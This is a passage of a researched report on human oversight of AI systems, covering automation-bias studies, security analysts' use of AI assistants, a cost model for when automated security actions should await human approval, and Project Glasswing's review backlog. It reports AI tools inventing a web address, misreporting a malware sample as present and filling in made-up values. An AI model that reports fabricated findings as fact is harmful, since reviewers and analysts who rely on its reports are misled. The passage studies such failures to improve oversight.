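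Feedback is hard to provide in many jobs where the law requires oversight. A benefits official who wrongly refuses a claim finds out only if the claimant appeals, perhaps months later. Some propose planting errors in the workload to test reviewers. This would also teach reviewers if someone told them afterwards what they had missed.

Training alone seems to leave much of the problem unsolved. Before the knee study began, Wang and colleagues showed the clinicians examples of correct and incorrect AI diagnoses and warned them not to rely on the system when its confidence was low. The clinicians were still misled most often when the AI's stated confidence was only 25%. A later trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave some physicians error-free advice from a language model and others advice that included mistakes. *The unintended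 negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports that the physicians showed significant automation bias even when the model was wrong. The trial shows that AI training did not remove the bias, but not whether training reduced it, because all the physicians had been trained.

Another approach is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer, so that it cannot narrow their search. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar designs, one that made people wait for the AI's answer and one that showed it only on request. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people disliked the ones that worked best. In Liu and colleagues' review of health care, however, teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the case passed from one to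 the other. The review compared whole ways of working, so it doesn't isolate the effect of deciding first.

The knee results give a rough idea of how accurate independent decisions could be. Working separately, the clinician and the AI were both wrong in 2.1% of readings. In another 17.7%, one was right and the other wrong. If a second specialist had looked at every disagreement and always chosen correctly, accuracy would have reached almost 98%, compared with the 96.4% that clinicians achieved when they saw the AI's answer. A real specialist would make some mistakes, and the first clinician would save no time, because she would have to read each scan properly before seeing the AI's answer.

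Wang and colleagues proposed a simpler change to the interface: hiding the AI's answer when it is more likely to mislead than to help. This meant hiding it for 16 of their 200 scans. They estimated that misled readings would fall from 132 to 77, while corrected readings would fall only from 833 to 806. Total errors would fall by less than 9%, from 290 to 265. They used the same readings to choose which answers to hide and to estimate the benefit, so a trial with new scans would probably show a smaller benefit.

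Organisations can also redesign the reviewer's job. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to find the AI's weak areas and concentrate on those, or to handle the borderline cases. The researchers did not measure whether this caught more errors, so their twelve design considerations are plausible, but their effect on accuracy is untested.

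The evidence is somewhat better for giving people and AI different parts of a task. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations with some division of labour did better, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. Their 2024 review had included only three experiments that assigned separate subtasks in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. The newer finding is a correlation, and tasks that divide easily may suit collaboration for other reasons. But it suggests that an organisation should ask what a person can contribute that the AI cannot before asking her to approve its answers.

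### Appeals and rare disasters

The person who hears an appeal adds information that many experiments leave out. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave the AI and the professionals the same facts about each applicant. This made the comparison clean, but the roofer's case depended on his sister's care for him, which was missing from the file. The professionals in the experiment thought they added most value by judging an individual's particular situation, which the design gave them no chance to do. A poor result for people who check an AI's answers against the same file is therefore weak evidence about an official who hears the claimant. The researchers in The Parliament Magazine mention child welfare staff who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm, and people in that job often know things about a family that no score includes.

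The experiments are even less informative about rare disasters, because researchers need errors to be common enough to count. The AI was wrong on 9% of the knee readings, and 30% of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong. If a system makes a catastrophic mistake once in 10,000 decisions, an experiment as large as the knee study would contain fewer than one on average. A reviewer who encounters such a mistake at work may have just seen thousands of correct answers in a row. She will probably be less alert than the people in the experiments, although the mistake may be so obvious that anyone would notice it.

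Average accuracy is the wrong measure of a human reviewer's value. Suppose an AI system at a waterworks adjusts the chlorine dose 10,000 times a year, and one of those adjustments would poison people. An engineer who reviews them all wrongly blocks 100 harmless adjustments and has a 50% chance of stopping the dangerous one. She lowers the system's accuracy from 99.99% to about 99%, but the town would be foolish to dismiss her for that reason, because she halves the chance of a poisoning. The town might do better to move her to other work and install an independent chlorine monitor that closes a valve at a fixed limit, if the monitor would stop the dangerous dose more than half the time.

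## Which security actions should wait for a person?

Whether a security action should wait for a person depends on how much harm a mistaken action or a delay could do. A firm should usually let software disconnect an employee's laptop without approval, because staff can reconnect it within minutes and an attacker may gain a lot from a delay. It should usually require a person's approval before software shuts down a production server, provided that person is good at spotting false alarms.

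Recent studies of security teams show much more about how analysts treat an AI system's advice than about how often they are right to reject it. A firm needs to know the latter before it decides what to automate.

### What analysts do with AI advice

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record, from a 14-month study of the security operations centre at a large American university. Two doctoral students worked regular shifts there as junior analysts, then built an AI assistant, the Companion, around the job they had learned. An analyst gives it a ticket, the record of one alert. The Companion checks the outside address against threat databases, searches the logs for the computer that contacted it, traces that computer to its owner and drafts a report. It can only read data, so a failed run wastes an investigation but changes nothing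 on the network.

Six experienced analysts used the Companion on 108 real tickets between late April and July 2026. They reused some or all of its text in 91% of their final reports, but agreed with its verdict in 67% and kept its recommendation in 69%. In the other 34 tickets, they deleted its proposed action and recommended none. They never added an action or chose a stronger one.

Analysts who deleted the action kept nearly as much of the draft as those who did not, so they seem to have trusted the Companion's evidence more than its judgement. Local knowledge explains some of the difference. Fifteen tickets were for alerts about a service that can open a tunnel into a private network. The Companion labelled these alerts uncertain, but the analysts closed them as harmless because students at the university often set up such tunnels, which none of the Companion's tools could look up.

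In seven tickets, the Companion called an alert malicious and the analyst called it benign. Banstola and colleagues regard six of these as judgement calls and one as a clear error by the Companion, which had read about a malware sample in the alert's background notes and reported it as if it were on the computer. In another ticket, the Companion invented a suspicious web address, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where it had come from.

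These results do not show that an approval step would have worked well. Nobody independently checked the tickets, so some of the 34 deleted actions may have been the right response to a real intrusion. Three analysts handled 100 of the 108 tickets, and they chose which ones to give the Companion. The researchers were also assessing a tool they had built.

They were somewhat reassured about over-reliance because the analysts read and changed the drafts. But the Companion was an unofficial tool that analysts used at their own risk, which gave them a reason to be careful. By the end, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

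The study does suggest that an approval screen should show the evidence behind the AI's findings. Analysts used the Companion on only three tickets in its first four weeks, when it reported its search results as text. The researchers then made it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, and in the last four weeks of the recorded period analysts used it for about 48% of the centre's tickets. The model could make up text about a search result but not a screenshot, so an analyst could check the evidence without repeating the search. The three main users probably saved 30–50% of their time per ticket, though that estimate relies on their memory of how long the work used to take.

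A second pair of doctoral students spent six months with the security team of a multinational company. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, report that the students and analysts built three tools together. One wrote database searches, one looked for computers that had stopped reporting to the security platform, and one drafted explanations of how an incident had happened. The search tool at first filled in made-up values. Analysts used it more after the students added examples from the analysts' work and let them paste in their own logs.

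Analysts at this company treated the tools' output as provisional until they had checked it. But one new recruit described starting investigations with the tool that explains incidents, so the worry that trainees may never learn to work without AI applies here too. The study had 18 participants at one company and did not measure whether the tools improved accuracy.

### From false alarms to missed attacks

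For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them. Most of them valued language models for writing reports and summarising threat news, but a majority rejected the models for core decisions such as detecting and analysing incidents.

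The interviewers asked about five risks, and participants rated over-reliance highest in almost every interview. They worried more about an analyst trusting a model that had wrongly dismissed an attack than about false alarms, a long-standing complaint among security teams. One security chief said their team had gone from chasing false alarms to missing attacks.

Analysts disagreed about locking accounts automatically. One considered automated responses too risky. Another thought waiting was riskier, because an administrator could unlock an account the next day. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees already used a language model to triage "impossible traveler" alerts, which are triggered when an account signs in from two distant places in less time than it would take to travel between them. The payroll clerk's foreign sign-in could trigger the same alert.

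A manager predicted that human review could disappear without anyone deciding to end it. People would see that the model works, skip one check because that is easier, and then skip more, until the model was making decisions that nobody had noticed handing over. A few participants admitted that they already did not always check a model's output.

Many people wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to human reviewers. That reduces missed attacks only if the reviewers do the check, and more false alarms give them more reason to skip it.

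The interviews record what practitioners believe, which may differ from how the tools perform. The participants were volunteers, mostly from Western Europe. Over-reliance was on the list the interviewers gave them. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so some opinions are about models that are now well out of date.

### Little evidence on full autonomy

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 core studies from 2015 to 2026 and concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work. Only a few of the studies tested a system in a working operations centre. Most relied on public datasets or simulations, and nine of eleven representative studies on linking alerts into incidents used the same family of test data.

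The survey is stronger evidence that research is lacking than that autonomous systems fail. Its studies also predate the strongest models of late 2026. A firm that wants to automate an action can gather some of the missing evidence itself by recording what the software would have done for a few months while analysts continue to make the decisions. Someone would then have to check which decisions were right.

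Real attacks are so rare among alerts that even accurate software can be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Ndichu and colleagues cite one operations centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or 100 in a million, were linked to true attacks. Suppose software flags 99 of those 100 but also flags 1% of the harmless alerts. That 1% is almost 10,000 alerts, so fewer than 1% of the software's flags are real attacks. For 90% of its flags to be real, it could wrongly flag only 11 harmless alerts in the million.

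That standard is very demanding, but perhaps not impossible. The survey includes a system that caught 99.6% of the most critical alerts at one company and wrongly flagged only 0.001% of the others, or ten in a million. Another company would need to test such a system on its own alerts before relying on those figures.

### Reviewing every alert

*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) describes a simulation in which software raises many false alarms, and having a person review every alert makes a security team miss more attacks. The model, from September 2026, has three detectors, which watch the network, individual computers and industrial equipment. Together they flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. An analyst reviews a random share of the alerts, and the system acts on the rest without review.

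When the share under human review rises from 12% to 100%, the share of harmless events that lead to action falls from 12.6% to 0.7%. But the share of attacks that do so also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%.

Detection falls because Aljumaily and colleagues assume that the analyst recognises 90% of the real attacks she reviews and rejects the rest. If she reviews everything, she loses 10% of the attacks that the detectors found (0.9836 × 0.90 = 0.885). If she recognised 99%, detection would be about 0.974, and a perfect reviewer would lose none. Nobody measured the 90% figure, and the simulation cannot show whether real analysts do better or worse. Automatic action also always works in the simulation. If it sometimes failed, review would look better by comparison.

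Full review could still be the right choice. If 2% of events are attacks, as in the simulation, moving from 12% to full review would prevent about 11,700 wrongful actions per 100,000 events but let through about 170 more attacks. That is roughly 68 wrongful actions avoided for each extra attack missed. Leaving aside the analysts' time, full review is better if a missed attack does less than 68 times as much harm as a wrongful action.

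Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that reviewing some alerts is better than reviewing none or all. Their equations for detection and false alarms do not establish this by themselves, because both quantities change linearly with the share of alerts reviewed. If each kind of mistake does a fixed amount of harm, a firm minimizes harm by reviewing either everything or nothing. Reviewing only some alerts becomes best if analysts get worse as they review more, or if the firm chooses which alerts they see instead of picking them at random. The paper leaves both possibilities to future work, but a firm can already reserve its analysts for the actions where a mistake would do the most harm.

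### When approval pays

The following calculation is this report's own illustration and uses invented costs. It compares letting software contain a suspected attack at once with making it wait for a reviewer's approval.

Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real and *F* the cost of a wrongful containment. If the software acts at once, false alarms cost the firm an average of (1 − *p*)*F* per alert. A reviewer who catches a share *h* of the false alarms saves (1 − *p*)*hF* per alert.

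Her review also has costs. She wrongly rejects a share *m* of the real attacks, each of which then costs *M*. She approves the others, but the wait lets the attacker do further damage, which costs *D*. Each review costs *c*, mainly for her time. Approval pays when

(1 − *p*)*hF* > *p*[(1 − *m*)*D* + *mM*] + *c*

Suppose 90% of the alerts are real (*p* = 0.9) and each review costs 20. The table applies the formula to a laptop, a production server with a good reviewer, and the same server with a reviewer who approves almost everything.

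| | Laptop | Server, good reviewer | Server, rubber stamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of false alarms stopped (*h*) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share of real attacks wrongly rejected (*m*) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Cost of a wrongful containment (*F*) | 500 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Cost of delay (*D*) | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost of a missed attack (*M*) | 20,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| **Approval saves** | 40 | 16,000 | 4,000 |
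| **Approval costs** | 1,775 | 8,795 | 5,375 |
| **Cheaper policy** | Act at once | Ask first | Act at once |

Wrongly disconnecting a laptop does too little harm to justify waiting for a person. Even a reviewer who never made a mistake would save only 50 per alert, while the delay and her time would cost 920.

Wrongly shutting down the server is so expensive that the firm should require a person's approval first, even though the software is right nine times out of ten. With the other figures unchanged, approval is worth its cost only if the reviewer stops at least 44% of the false alarms.

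Requiring approval for the server isn't worthwhile if the reviewer is a rubber stamp. She blocks fewer responses to real attacks, so approval costs less than before, but she also blocks far fewer responses to false alarms. Most of the remaining cost comes from the wait, so a weak reviewer can be worth consulting if she answers quickly. If a faster answer cut the cost of delay from 5,000 to 3,000, approval would cost 3,593 and would be worthwhile again.

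The case for automation is also stronger when the software is right more often. With the good reviewer, the firm should stop asking a person about the server if more than about 94% of the alerts are real. If the software were much worse, and fewer than about 16% of the alerts were real, the firm should ask even about the laptop.

The firm cannot take *p* directly from the software's confidence score, because a detector may give a score of 90% to alerts of which only 60% are real. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) correct the scores statistically before using them in a related rule for deciding whether to escalate an alert. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a needless investigation, the rule is to escalate any alert with at least a 9% chance of being real. They tested it on a public dataset with fixed decision rules in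 place of analysts, so the test doesn't show how people would respond to the corrected scores.

### What the sum leaves out

The calculation includes only the firm's costs, which may be small even when the harm to someone else is large. A delivery platform that wrongly locks out a self-employed courier may lose almost nothing, while the courier loses a week's income. If the courier has a legal right to human intervention, that right applies however expensive the review is. When an action threatens someone's livelihood or could lead to discipline, the firm should decide what it owes that person before it compares costs.

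The sum also doesn't show who should be held responsible for a bad result. If the software shuts down the server because someone entered 200,000 for *F*, that person helped make the decision, possibly months earlier. The head of security is unlikely to know what an hour without the server would cost, so the head of production should help set the figure and share responsibility for it.

Most of the inputs are uncertain. The firm can estimate *h* and *m* by planting false alarms and simulated attacks among the reviewer's requests, but it may never have suffered the kind of attack whose cost it needs to estimate. If a missed attack on the server cost 300,000 instead of 100,000, approval would cost 17,795 and no longer save money. Attackers can also change the inputs, for example by triggering false alarms so that the software stops production.

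The inputs also change over the day. Suppose nobody can answer a request at night, and the wait until morning raises the cost of delay to 15,000. Approval then costs 17,345, so the firm should let the software act without approval. But if nobody is there to restart a server that the software has wrongly shut down, *F* is also higher at night. If *F* is 250,000, approval saves 20,000, which is more than it costs, so the firm should require approval or pay someone to be on call.

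If plausible figures lead to opposite conclusions, the firm may do better to change the action than to argue about the figures. The software could block the server's internet connections but leave it running the production line. Suppose a wrongful block costs 20,000. With the server's other costs unchanged, waiting for approval of the block would save only 1,600 per alert and cost 8,795. The software can therefore impose the block immediately, which limits what an attacker can do while a person decides whether to approve the full shutdown.

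### When people become the bottleneck

A cost of 20 per review holds only if the reviewer has time, but AI can produce work faster than people can check it.

The search for software flaws has already run into this problem. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers its most advanced models to help them find and fix vulnerabilities. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), an article for Infosecurity Magazine, reports that by the company's count the project had found 37,966 possible flaws as of 2 November. Of these, 4,866 were with the people who maintain the software and not yet marked as fixed, and another 217 were marked as fixed.

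Checking the findings was part of the problem. Anthropic said in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". That is about 33 reviews a day since the launch. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the critical analysis behind the article, shows that the project added 11,813 findings between 8 September and 2 November, or about 215 a day, while the number of fixes rose by 15.

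Waiting has made some of the work worthless. The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to 1,670 over those eight weeks. VulnCheck, a security company, had warned in September that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else will find and fix the flaw first.

Anthropic responded by offering maintainers a tool to request scans and sort the results themselves. It also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. This shifts the work of sorting out false reports from Anthropic's reviewers to maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. According to Poireault, he found that 19 of the first 34 he assessed were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, though other projects may have fared better.

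The count of 217 probably understates how many flaws people have fixed. VulnCheck's tracker lists 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about twice as many as the company had marked as fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the public record covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (30 November 2026) gives a later, higher count of 629 confirmed patches among 5,087 vulnerabilities in open-source projects. That is still only about 12%, and the totals do not show how much of the delay came from checking reports rather than writing repairs.

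An approval queue can back up in the same way. Suppose that during an attack, security software proposes disconnecting 300 laptops and shutting down ten servers in one eight-hour shift, and an analyst needs five minutes for each request. She can answer 96 of the 310. If she takes them in random order, about seven of the ten servers will still be waiting when her shift ends. An assistant like the Companion might halve the time she needs by gathering the evidence, but 118 requests would still go unanswered. If the firm lets the software disconnect laptops without approval, she has up to 48 minutes for each server.
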